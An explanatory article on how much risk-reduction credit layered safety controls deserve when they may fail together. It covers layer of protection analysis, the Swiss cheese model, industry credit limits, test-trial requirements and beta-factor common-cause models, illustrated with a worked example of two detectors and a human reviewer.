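# How much credit a defensive control can be given when layers of security may fail together

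## Layers, credit and the multiplication of failure rates

Layered security, or defence in depth, places several controls between a hazard and the harm it could do, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. A control (or safeguard) is a device, program, procedure or person whose job is to stop a harmful sequence of events. Examples are a relief valve on a pressure vessel and a clerk who checks a payment before releasing it. Nuclear and chemical engineers have long designed plants this way, and specialists in computer security and AI safety have adopted the idea. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, which calls for multiple independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Most of the difficulty comes from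 the requirement that the layers be independent.

Analysts decide how much safer the layers make a system by giving each control a number. This number is the control's credit, the reduction in risk that the analyst claims for it. A control with no credit may still be useful, but the analyst calculates the risk as if it were absent. Credit always applies to a particular scenario, which is one starting event paired with one bad outcome. For example, a sprinkler gets credit against fire but not against burglary. A layer is a control, or a group of controls, that the analyst counts as one line of defence in a given scenario. It has to pass certain tests before it counts separately.

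### Failure on demand

The usual measure of a control is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. Primatech's *Layers of protection analysis* explains that a demand arises whenever the process reaches a condition that calls for the protection to act. A smoke alarm's flat battery can go unnoticed for a year because the demand comes only when there is a fire. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. For a detector, a demand is the arrival of something it ought to catch, so its PFD is its miss rate.

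Engineers often convert the PFD to a risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD, so a PFD of 0.1 gives a factor of 10 and a PFD of 0.01 a factor of 100. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry, multiplies the frequency of a starting event by the PFDs of the layers. LOPA analysts work in orders of magnitude and, according to Primatech, usually give a PFD to no more than two significant figures.

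A set of training slides, *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), gives an example with two layers. The initiating cause occurs 2.5 times a year. The first layer reduces this by a factor of 10, to 0.25 times a year, and the second by a factor of 100, to 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years. Together, the layers reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000.

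That last step compares two frequencies, which is a sounder way to define risk reduction than taking the reciprocal of a PFD. The consultancy Kenexis warns in *Risk Reduction Factor* that the reciprocal formula is true only under narrow circumstances. If the second layer tends to fail on the same occasions as the first, the ratio of the two frequencies still gives the true reduction, while the product of the two reciprocals overstates it.

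### The event tree and the running example

An event tree is a diagram of what can follow from an initiating event. It forks at each layer, with one branch where the layer holds and another where it fails and the sequence moves on to the next fork. Every path ends in an outcome, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it.

A hypothetical system faces 100 serious attempts a year, such as fraudulent payments or smuggled parcels. It has two automatic detectors, A and B, and a human reviewer, C, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If the three miss independently, the tree has four outcomes.

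| Path through the tree | Probability per attempt | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| A catches the attempt | 0.9 | 90 |
| A misses, B catches | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 9 |
| A and B miss, C catches | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.9 |
| A, B and C all miss | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.1 |

The last line is the baseline, where 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 successful attempts a year, or one every ten years on average. The chance of at least one success in any given year is then a little under 10%.

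The example gives 100 successes a year without credit for any control and 0.1 with credit for all three. Safety analysts call these the unmitigated and mitigated results, and they compute both. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Roll-out* (2015), a slide deck on the American standard for safety analysis at nuclear facilities, lists methods for both evaluations together with the selection of controls. Parvati Consulting (2022), in slides for a workshop of the department's contractors, explained that the unmitigated risk helps the analyst rank hazards and work out which controls they need, while the mitigated risk helps show whether those controls are adequate.

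The unmitigated figure is also worth reporting because the factor of 1,000 between 100 and 0.1 rests entirely on claims about A, B and C. A reader who sees only the 0.1 cannot tell whether a system faces few attempts or faces many and relies on its detectors to stop them. A system that faces few attempts would be much less exposed if a detector turned out to be worthless.

### The exact formula

The baseline used a miss rate of 10% for B. That is B's rate over all attempts, the figure a tester would get by running B alone. In the tree, though, B makes a difference only on the attempts that A has already missed, and its miss rate on those may be quite different. The exact expression is

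successes a year = attempts a year × P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses) × P(C misses | A and B miss)

where P stands for probability and the upright bar means "given that". This is a product of conditional probabilities, and it holds for any three layers whatever the relations between them. With more layers the product grows by one factor each, and each new factor is conditional on the failure of all the layers before it.

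Plain multiplication applies in the special case where the layers fail independently, meaning that each layer's failure rate is the same whether or not the others have failed. B then misses 10% of the attempts that A missed, just as it misses 10% of all attempts, and C misses 10% of the attempts that both A and B missed.

Suppose instead that A misses 10 of the 100 attempts and B misses 5 of those 10, along with 5 of the 90 that A caught. B's overall miss rate is still 10%, and a tester who examined B alone would correctly report that. But B now stops only half of what gets past A, so its risk reduction factor in this chain is 2, not the 10 implied by its test result. If C still misses a tenth of what remains, 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 attempts succeed each year. That is five times the baseline obtained by multiplying the three published miss rates, even though each rate is accurate.

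### How far the total can move

If all we know is that detectors A and B each miss 10% of attempts, their joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 10% if B misses exactly the attempts that A misses, in which case B adds nothing. It is 1% if the misses are independent, and zero if B catches everything that A misses. An ordinary camera that fails in the dark and an infrared sensor that fails in bright sun would have a joint miss rate close to zero.

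If two detectors have miss rates a and b, the rate at which both miss the same attack is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is higher. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. With good detectors the lower bound is nearly always zero, because two small sets of misses need not overlap.

With C included, the running example can produce anywhere from 0 to 10 successes a year. The baseline, which assumes independence, is 0.1. If that assumption is wrong, an analyst may have overestimated the number of successes by at most 0.1 a year or underestimated it by as much as 9.9.

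All three layers also need to be tested together on the same cases, because testing them in pairs can hide a shared failure. Suppose testers find that each pair of layers jointly misses 1% of attempts, exactly as independence predicts. The third layer could still miss every attempt that the other two miss. All three would then miss 1% of attempts together, and the system would suffer one successful attempt a year, ten times the baseline.

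### Common-cause and cascading failure

One of the two ways layers can fail together is common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes two or more controls fail. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) describes a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. A power cut disables them all, even if each is an excellent product.

On 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last, a low-voltage switch, held. Ee and colleagues retell the story as a warning against relying on a single layer or a handful of them, but it is equally a warning about multiplying failure rates. If the designers had rated each mechanism at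 one failure in a hundred (an invented figure), the product would have been one in a hundred million. Once the aircraft had broken up, only the switch remained, so the chance of all four failing was one in a hundred, or higher if the crash had also made the switch less reliable.

In a cascading failure, the failure of one control makes another fail or work less well. For example, when a trailer held to a car by two safety chains comes off its hitch, one chain may snap, jerking the full load onto the other and snapping it too. The second chain fails because the first did, not because an outside cause struck both. Primatech's *Understanding Dependent Failures in Process Safety* makes the same distinction between dependence on another component's failure and dependence on a common cause or condition.

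Usage elsewhere is looser. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, states that such failures are major contributors to the risk from nuclear power plants but have no standard definition.

Both kinds can raise the conditional probabilities in the formula, and an analyst can't tell them apart from a count of joint misses alone. The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A second power supply would help the building with the dead alarms, while the trailer needs a chain that can take the whole load on its own. Modellers can quantify the shared part of the failure rate, and the beta factor is the simplest way to do so.

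### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence is a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The cheese was a later addition to a model by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) drew the parts of an organisation, including its defences, as planes one behind another, and wrote of a "trajectory of opportunity" through multiple defences.

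Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the Swiss cheese drawing to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, suggested the comparison to cheese in the early 1990s. Reason published the familiar version, simplified for medical readers, in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

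The Swiss cheese model represents single controls quite well. A slice with holes over a tenth of its area is a fair image of a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. But when two such slices are stacked, the open area may be anything from zero to a tenth, and the picture gives no reason to expect one figure over another. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, objects that the model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observes that the metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, which makes it poorly suited to describing attackers who look for the holes.

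Reason's original paper covers this point much better than the picture that made him famous. It is about what he calls latent failures, bad decisions about design, maintenance or staffing that do no harm until something triggers them. He cites an analysis that found 387 root causes in 180 nuclear industry event reports. Operators initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest came from maintenance or managers' decisions. Such causes can easily affect several layers at once, since one maintenance department may look after every valve in the plant. Reason also notes that the test plan at Chernobyl required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and that they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences themselves.

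Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason on similar grounds. They argue that critics have attacked the 2000 version and neglected earlier ones, including a 1993 diagram with a separate path from managerial decisions directly to the barriers. They also quote Reason's reply that he never intended a scientific model on that level. This is a fair defence of the picture, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to derive a number from it.

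An example from medicine, the field for which Reason simplified the drawing, shows how layers can fail together in a way the number may not reflect. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient: a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a signature on the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second look at the record and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail at once, because the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, a hurried technician may mislabel the film, and an unconscious patient cannot confirm anything. AHRQ gives no rates, but it judges that in health care the slices line up "distressingly commonly", and that a single slice may be all that protects the patient from the hazard. In the running example,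 a single working layer means 10 successes a year.

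## What a safeguard must show before it is counted

In the example with detectors A and B and reviewer C, whether the analyst estimates 0.1 or 10 successes a year depends on how many of the controls may be counted. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a safeguard must pass a series of tests to count as an independent protection layer (IPL). The analyst multiplies by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each IPL and leaves out any safeguard that fails a test.

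Several chemical companies developed the method internally, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook in 2001. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says that analysts have probably carried out several million LOPAs, and that the simple arithmetic gives the right order of magnitude as long as analysts keep to the rules. Bridges and Dowell were also principal authors of the textbook.

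### Effective, independent and auditable

At a minimum, a safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable, according to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*. It is effective if, working as designed, it prevents the harm in the scenario under study.

A worksheet in *LOPA in Action* by Bridges and Casarez (2020) gives no credit to several of a plant's safeguards. A feed drum will burst if hot liquid at 1,200 pounds per square inch flows back into it from a reactor, which can happen when the feed pumps trip by mistake, about once in ten years. The ordinary control system gets no credit because it would respond to the low flow by opening a return line, which is the wrong action. The operators get none because the drum can burst within seconds. Two check valves in the main line get none because the plant has no programme for inspecting or testing them. The worksheet credits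 only an automatic shut-off valve, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and a pair of relief valves, either of which is enough, with a joint PFD of 0.001. The estimated burst frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 per year, or one in 100,000 years, which meets the target of one in 10,000.

An IPL must also reduce the frequency of harm by at least a factor of ten, so its PFD must be 0.1 or lower. Three independent controls that each stop 80% of attempts would together let through only 0.8%, yet LOPA gives them no credit. The talk abstract *LOPA: When the Solution Becomes the Problem!* (2016) lists the exclusion of important safeguards among the results of applying the method too rigidly. However, a factor of two or three is smaller than the usual error in these figures, and an analyst who could claim several such factors could easily reach any target.

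Bridges and Casarez require that no single failure disable two independent protection layers (IPLs) and that the initiating event disable none. An operator whose mistake starts the sequence therefore cannot also count as the layer that stops it. A cooling pump that runs on mains electricity gets no credit in a scenario that begins with a power cut. Bridges and colleagues would let analysts count a work group, such as one operating shift, only once per scenario, so a second operator on the same shift does not add another factor of ten in risk reduction.

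If two safeguards share a cause of failure, Primatech recommends crediting only one of them. The cautious choice is the one with the higher probability of failure on demand, though an analyst may instead choose the one called on first. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) cannot give partial credit for partial independence. Bridges and colleagues insist that when layers are not independent, analysts replace LOPA with event trees or fault trees, which can include the shared parts explicitly.

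They have also seen companies get round the rule by splitting one safety function into two. Suppose two sensors feed one logic unit, which can close either of two valves. The company counts this as two layers, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiplies their PFDs to get a lower figure than the PFD of the whole function. But both layers depend on the same logic unit, and a single cause can disable both sensors or both valves.

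The third test is whether anyone can check the safeguard. Bridges and Casarez require regular maintenance, test records that support the claimed PFD, and an audit of those records, typically after the first year and then every five years. For a safeguard that relies on people, the records come from drills. To claim a PFD of 0.1, a site needs data showing that people take the right action in time on 90% of occasions. A claim of 0.01 requires 99%. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

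Reviewer C would often fail this test. Suppose C works from experience, keeps no record of the cases let through, and has never been tested with planted cases. C may well catch nine attempts in ten, but nobody can show it, so C gets no credit. The calculated rate rises from 0.1 to 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 success a year. The system is no less safe, and a programme of planted cases could restore the factor of ten even if C does not improve.

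### The seven attributes

The CCPS has proposed a longer list of seven core attributes, which Primatech describes. The right-hand column below applies them to detector A, using invented faults as examples.

| Attribute | What it requires | How detector A might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The safeguard works regardless of what started the sequence and of what happened to other layers | A and B run on the same server |
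| Functionality | It acts as expected, and in time, in every operating mode where the hazard can arise | A flags a payment after the money has left |
| Integrity | It achieves the claimed PFD, given its design and management | A misses 30% of attempts, not 10% |
| Reliability | It operates to specification for a stated period under all relevant conditions | A crashes when traffic is heavy |
| Auditability | People can check periodically that it works | A keeps no logs |
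| Access security | Physical and administrative barriers prevent unauthorised changes | Any clerk can switch A off |
| Management of change | Someone formally reviews and approves modifications | An engineer adjusts A's threshold without review |

A good PFD is therefore only part of the case for a safeguard. Analysts also have to decide where the safeguard begins and ends, which Bridges and colleagues have found the hardest rule to teach. For example, company studies put the PFD of a relief valve itself between 0.001 and 0.02. But many relief valves have a block valve upstream or downstream, which workers close for maintenance and sometimes forget to reopen. The same studies found block valves wrongly closed 1% to 4% of the time, even when a tag certified that they were sealed open.

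A reliable valve gives no protection if a block valve in the same pipe has been left closed. The CCPS's 2015 guidelines therefore set the probability of failure on demand at 0.1 for a valve that can be blocked in this way. A site can claim a lower probability only if independent audits show an error rate below 0.005, or if it installs something more dependable than a tag, such as a three-way valve that always leaves one path open. An exemption list that someone forgot to clear might disable a detector in the same way.

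When demands are frequent, multiplying a device's PFD by the number of demands can overstate the accident rate. A device that breaks down between annual tests stays broken for half a year on average, so its PFD is roughly half its yearly failure rate. Bridges and colleagues give the case of a device with a PFD of 0.01 that faces ten demands a year. Multiplying gives 0.1 accidents a year, but the device breaks only 0.02 times a year and each breakdown causes one accident, at the next demand, so the correct rate is 0.02 accidents a year. This correction does not apply to a detector such as A, which can miss one attempt and catch the next. For A, 100 attempts at a 10% miss rate result in ten misses on average.

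### Ceilings in the process industry

Even a safeguard that passes every test may have a limit on its credit. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running normally, from the separate safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. Engineers design the safety system to a safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which ends at 0.00001.

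The current second edition of IEC 61511 (2016, amended in 2017) limits the risk reduction factor of a control system layer to 10. The first edition (2003), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces, required a factor "below 10". A designer who wanted more had to build the control system to the safety standard. Because the control system can also start an accident, the standard also forbids analysts to assume that it fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in eleven years. Kenexis calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

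The second edition, unlike the first, also limits how many layers may run through the control system. If a control system failure starts the scenario, the analyst may count one further control system layer. If something else starts it, the analyst may count two. The IEC's *Functional safety: Explanation and rationale for changes* (2020) lists these limits among the changes between editions.

Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis and works on the standard's American committee, illustrates the limit with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system regulates the flow, sounds an alarm when a tube gets too hot, and can turn the flame down to a minimum. If the scenario starts with a fault in the flow control, the analyst may count the alarm or the turn-down but not both. The turn-down would probably not qualify anyway, because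 it relies on the same flow sensor as the failed control loop. If the scenario starts with a pump failure, both can count.

Credit is limited to two layers because they share a processor, even if their sensors, input and output cards, and valves are separate. Marszal reports that fault tree analysis supports a combined risk reduction factor of 100 for such a pair and rules out 1,000. In a hypothetical example, if the processor fails on one demand in 1,000 and each layer fails for its own reasons on one in ten, two layers fail together on about 1.1% of demands, a factor of about 90. A third layer would raise the factor only to about 500, half the 1,000 obtained by multiplying the three layers' individual factors.

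A backup controller does not solve the problem. The standard excludes a "hot" backup, which takes over when the main controller fails, because the two controllers share parts and firmware. Marszal adds that the backup takes over only if something detects the main controller's failure.

When instruments alone must reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, the second edition adds three requirements, according to Kenexis. Designers must first reconsider whether they can make the process inherently safer or use safeguards that are not instruments. They must then re-examine common-cause failures among the instrumented layers. If they still need the full factor, they must calculate the effect of the dependencies instead of multiplying the layers' separate factors. One example is a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that can overheat in a runaway reaction and release flammable gas. Its only protection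 is instrumentation, and events that could start a runaway occur at least once every ten years.

A single function at SIL 4 is even rarer. The 2003 edition tells designers to avoid one where reasonably practicable. It permits one only if analysis and testing explicitly demonstrate that the function meets its target, or if there is extensive operating experience with the components and enough data on hardware failures. Marszal says in another Kenexis episode that anyone whose risk analysis calls for SIL 4 should probably start over.

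Human operators can also be given only limited credit. Older guidance from HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a typical PFD of 0.1 for an operator who must act on demand in a well-designed system. It allows 0.01 at best, and only if alarms, instructions and training are designed with exceptional care and continually reviewed. Reviewer C's miss rate of 10% is therefore what HSE would expect of a well-supported operator, but it would be optimistic for someone who has to skim hundreds of cases an hour.

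### Limits in nuclear, car and aircraft engineering

Nuclear regulators are especially cautious about software. Software fails when an input reaches a mistake in its design, rather than through wear. Every copy contains the same mistake, so a second copy gives no protection. Under a common position of nuclear regulators, available from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), assessors cannot rely on testing the finished code alone and must also examine how its developers specified, designed and wrote it. A research report for ONR likewise concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

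*Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* quotes a passage from the British Safety Assessment Principles that calls for appropriate standards and practices throughout development when a system's reliability depends heavily on software. For common-cause failure of redundant equipment, British nuclear engineers usually cite a limit from the same principles of one failure in 100,000 demands, and a limit of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for complex or novel systems. These limits reflect a judgement about how low a failure probability data and analysis can support. An engineer who multiplies two probabilities of failure on demand of 0.001 gets one in a million, which is lower than any of these limits allows.

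Other rules accept weaker components if they are independent. A note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system to meet a SIL 3 requirement together, which follows from multiplying their risk reduction factors. The car industry standard ISO 26262 has a similar rule. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets a designer split a D requirement between two elements built to level B if they are sufficiently independent. In civil aviation, the guideline ARP4754A normally calls for development at level A where a failure would be catastrophic, but it can accept two independent items at level B.

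The letter grades in car and aircraft safety standards describe how rigorously an element was developed, not how likely it is to fail. Nobody has shown that two car elements graded B fail together as rarely as one graded D fails. Splitting a safety requirement between two elements is justified on the grounds that a mistake in one is unlikely to be matched by a mistake in the other. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the two elements are independent.

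In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that if engineers have only weak evidence about a component, another part of the system must compensate, such as a "guard" that checks the component's behaviour during operation. Engineers need strong evidence about the guard itself, so that they can rely on one well-understood component instead of two doubtful ones.

### How many trials a figure needs

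How much testing would justify a claim that detector A misses no more than 10% of attempts? Suppose testers present A with n attempts and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, and each trial is independent of the others, the probability of a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector with a miss rate of 10% would pass ten trials 35% of the time, so ten clean trials are weak evidence. The usual standard is 95% confidence, meaning that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would produce a clean run no more than 5% of the time. This requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

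n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p the answer is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| PFD claimed | Factor | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Supporting a tenfold lower probability of failure on demand (PFD) takes about ten times as many trials. If the safeguard fails once during testing, testers also need more trials, 46 in total to support a PFD of 0.1 and 473 to support 0.01.

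A reviewer who succeeds in nine of ten drills may still miss 30% of real cases, since a reviewer with that miss rate would do at least that well about 15% of the time. Bridges and colleagues mention sites that believe their equipment is better than the textbook figures, based on perhaps 20 years of operation. For a single device tested once a year, 20 clean tests show only that its probability of failure on demand is below about 0.14, at 95% confidence, which is not low enough to qualify it as an independent protection layer. A plant can pool the records of many similar devices, but only if they work in similar conditions, because a relief valve in clean gas performs very differently from one in acid.

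The table also shows that assuming independence saves about 2,900 trials. Testers would need 2,995 trials of the whole system to establish directly that A, B and C together miss no more than one attempt in 1,000. They need only 29 trials of each control, or 87 in total, to establish a miss rate of no more than 0.1 for each, but those trials do not test whether the controls fail independently.

This reasoning holds only if the trials resemble real demands. If the planted cases are easier than real ones, or come from one familiar type, 2,995 clean trials are weak evidence of how the detector will perform on the cases that matter. The assumption is false if an adversary picks the hardest cases. The detector must also stay the same, because a software update can introduce faults that the earlier trials could not have revealed.

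### Where testing runs out

Some systems need failure rates so low that no feasible test could establish them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a requirement that an aircraft failure be "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". Engineers usually translate this as one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the system would need about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand copies would need about 340 years.

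Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether the problem could be avoided by having separate teams write several versions of the program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the versions fail independently, the combined failure rate would be very low. But to confirm that the versions fail independently, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which would require the same impossibly long test.

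Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record allows an observer to predict. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and that the observer began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The probability that it runs for a further s hours without failing is then

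t / (t + s)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is one half. To be nearly certain that it will survive a billion hours, testers must have run it for much longer than that or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in good development practice, experience with earlier products and the use of diverse versions, and concluded that none could support claims at this level.

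Aviation's record partly answers both papers. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its specification, although verification relies mostly on code review, static analysis and testing. They attribute the accidents that occurred to mistakes about what the system should do. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. So software can be far more reliable than its tests could prove. But the record doesn't help an engineer show this in advance for a new system, and it comes from an industry with long experience of one kind of product.

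### Complaints from the method's originators

Bridges and colleagues' main complaint about LOPA is that analysts take PFDs from a published list and never check that they hold at their own plant. The lists can also be wrong. The 2001 textbook gave a relief valve a PFD of 0.001 in an example table, but the 2015 guidelines give 0.01 as more likely, based on industry data. If 0.01 is right, every analysis that used 0.001 gave the relief valve ten times too much credit.

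They also describe analysts who "cook" a result that misses its target by multiplying in extra probabilities, such as the chance that nobody is nearby when the accident happens. In one example, a heated water pipe in Houston loses power once a year, and the temperature is below freezing for about one week in 52. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 freezes a year, but this is too low because cold weather causes some of the power cuts. If it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze once a year, about 50 times as often as estimated. They recommend leaving such factors out because analysts almost always misuse them.

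Bridges and colleagues argue that a typical PFD is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They expect the errors to go in the same direction rather than cancel, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after every layer. In the running example, if poor management raised all three miss rates from 10% to 30%, there would be 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 successes a year, 27 times the baseline, even if the layers were otherwise independent.

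For this reason they regard any calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year as meaningless. As evidence they cite nuclear power, where licensing calculations put the risk of a meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count five published meltdowns and three unpublished ones in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is roughly a thousand times the predicted rate. They give no source for the count, and it combines reactors with very different designs and safety standards, so the comparison is a rough warning against trusting very small calculated risks but a poor estimate of how wrong they are.

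Despite this, the originators of LOPA have not given up on order-of-magnitude rules. They estimate that LOPA can handle 99% of the cases that might need a quantitative risk assessment, in a tenth of the time, and they find it more consistent than the judgement of an inexperienced team. A coarse scale also avoids suggesting precision that the data lack. But they object to the overuse of LOPA. They expected companies to apply it to 1% to 5% of scenarios, after a team had identified the hazards by discussion, but some clients insist on applying it to all of them. Bridges (2009) had already made the same complaint in *Key Issues with Implementing LOPA (Layer of Protection Analysis)*. Study and Champion (2012) summarise the problem as "simplified does not mean simple" in *More LOPA Misapplied*.

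LOPA's originators advise distrusting the numbers it produces and using them to compare ways of reducing risk. This is sound when the same error affects both options. If the system faces 300 attempts a year rather than 100, a control with a PFD of 0.01 still reduces risk more than one with a PFD of 0.1. The comparison is less reliable when the options differ in how they depend on the existing layers. Suppose the choice for a third detector is between one that works much like A and one that works on a different principle. Once the analyst has accepted both as independent, each gets the same factor of ten under LOPA, although the first may catch almost nothing that A misses.

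## Models of common-cause failure

An analyst who uses layer of protection analysis (LOPA) must give a second layer either full credit or none. Nuclear engineers can give partial credit by using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would cause a severe reactor accident, including failures in which a single cause disables several redundant components at once. Bäckström, He and colleagues argue in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (2026) that full credit for redundancy can hide risks, while no credit leaves a plant's owners unable to tell which safety investments are worth making.

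### Grouping components and adding a shared event

The analyst starts from a fault tree, a diagram that begins with an unwanted event and branches down through the failures that could produce it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every failure below it occurs, while an OR gate requires only one. In a cooling system with three pumps, any one of which can do the job, loss of cooling sits above an AND gate with the three pump failures beneath it. If the pumps fail independently, the analyst can multiply their failure probabilities to get the probability of losing cooling.

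Before multiplying failure probabilities, the analyst looks for sets of components that could fail from the same cause, which engineers call common-cause component groups. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the American standard for these assessments lists four things that components may share: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Three pumps of the same make, in the same room and serviced by the same crew, clearly belong in one group.

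The analyst then breaks each pump's failure into the events that could produce it. Pump 1 can fail alone, with pump 2, with pump 3, or with both, and an OR gate joins these four events. The event in which all three fail together also appears under the gates for pumps 2 and 3. If it occurs, the system stops cooling, however rarely the pumps fail independently.

For three similar pumps, the chance that any particular one fails is

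Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

where Q₁ is the chance that the pump fails alone, Q₂ the chance that a shared cause takes out a particular pair, and Q₃ the chance that a shared cause takes out all three. The 2 is there because each pump belongs to two pairs. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, describe this equation as the basis of the model that the NRC uses. The total, Q, is the easy part, since every pump failure counts towards it. The models below are different ways of dividing Q into its parts.

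Choosing the groups takes considerable judgement. The NRC acknowledges that there is no guidance on how to weigh the four shared features, or on whether a different manufacturer is enough to take a component out of a group. In practice, analysts mostly group redundant components within one system, because the data are organized that way. Some analysts have created too many groups to avoid missing anything. One plant's models have five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups, which counts the same danger several times.

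The NRC proposes putting redundant components in one group if analysts use the same data for each component's individual failures. This rule is easy to apply, but the NRC concedes that it can overstate or understate the chance of joint failure. Generators of different designs may share failure data but be less likely to fail together than the model implies. The rule also excludes a backup generator of another type from the group, even though the same crew may maintain it in similar surroundings.

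Different machines can also contain similar parts. In 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps of one American reactor, although the pumps had different drives so that they would not fail together. The NRC still recommends leaving such shared parts out of the model, because there is so little data that including them would add more uncertainty than insight. It also leaves out failures that cross from one system to another, such as a defect in a breaker that several systems use, and acknowledges that this understates the risk.

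The running example requires the same kind of judgement. Detectors A and B might share a supplier or a set of training examples, which would put them in one group. Reviewer C, though a person, may have learned the job from the same manual that the developers of A and B used to decide what counts as an attack.

### The beta factor

The simplest model uses a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its redundant partners. If a component fails with probability p, shared causes account for βp and causes specific to that component account for the remaining (1 − β)p.

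Two such components both fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each fails for its own reasons at the same time. The shared cause is one event, so its probability enters once. The private failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Adding the two routes gives

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The formula gives p², the ordinary product, when β = 0, and p when β = 1, where the second component adds nothing. It ignores the small chance that both routes occur on the same demand, but ignoring this changes the answer by less than 1% in the case that follows.

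Suppose that A and B form a group with β = 0.1, and that C remains independent. A and B each miss 10% of attempts, so both miss 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.01 + 0.0081, or 1.81%. The expected number of successful attempts is then 100 × 0.0181 × 0.1 = 0.181 a year, nearly double the baseline of 0.1. If C belongs to the same group, the chance that all three miss is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, which gives 1.07 successful attempts a year. Adding C to the group raises the rate far more than linking A and B did.

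| Layers in the group | Successes a year if independent | Successes a year with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.007 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.0006 |

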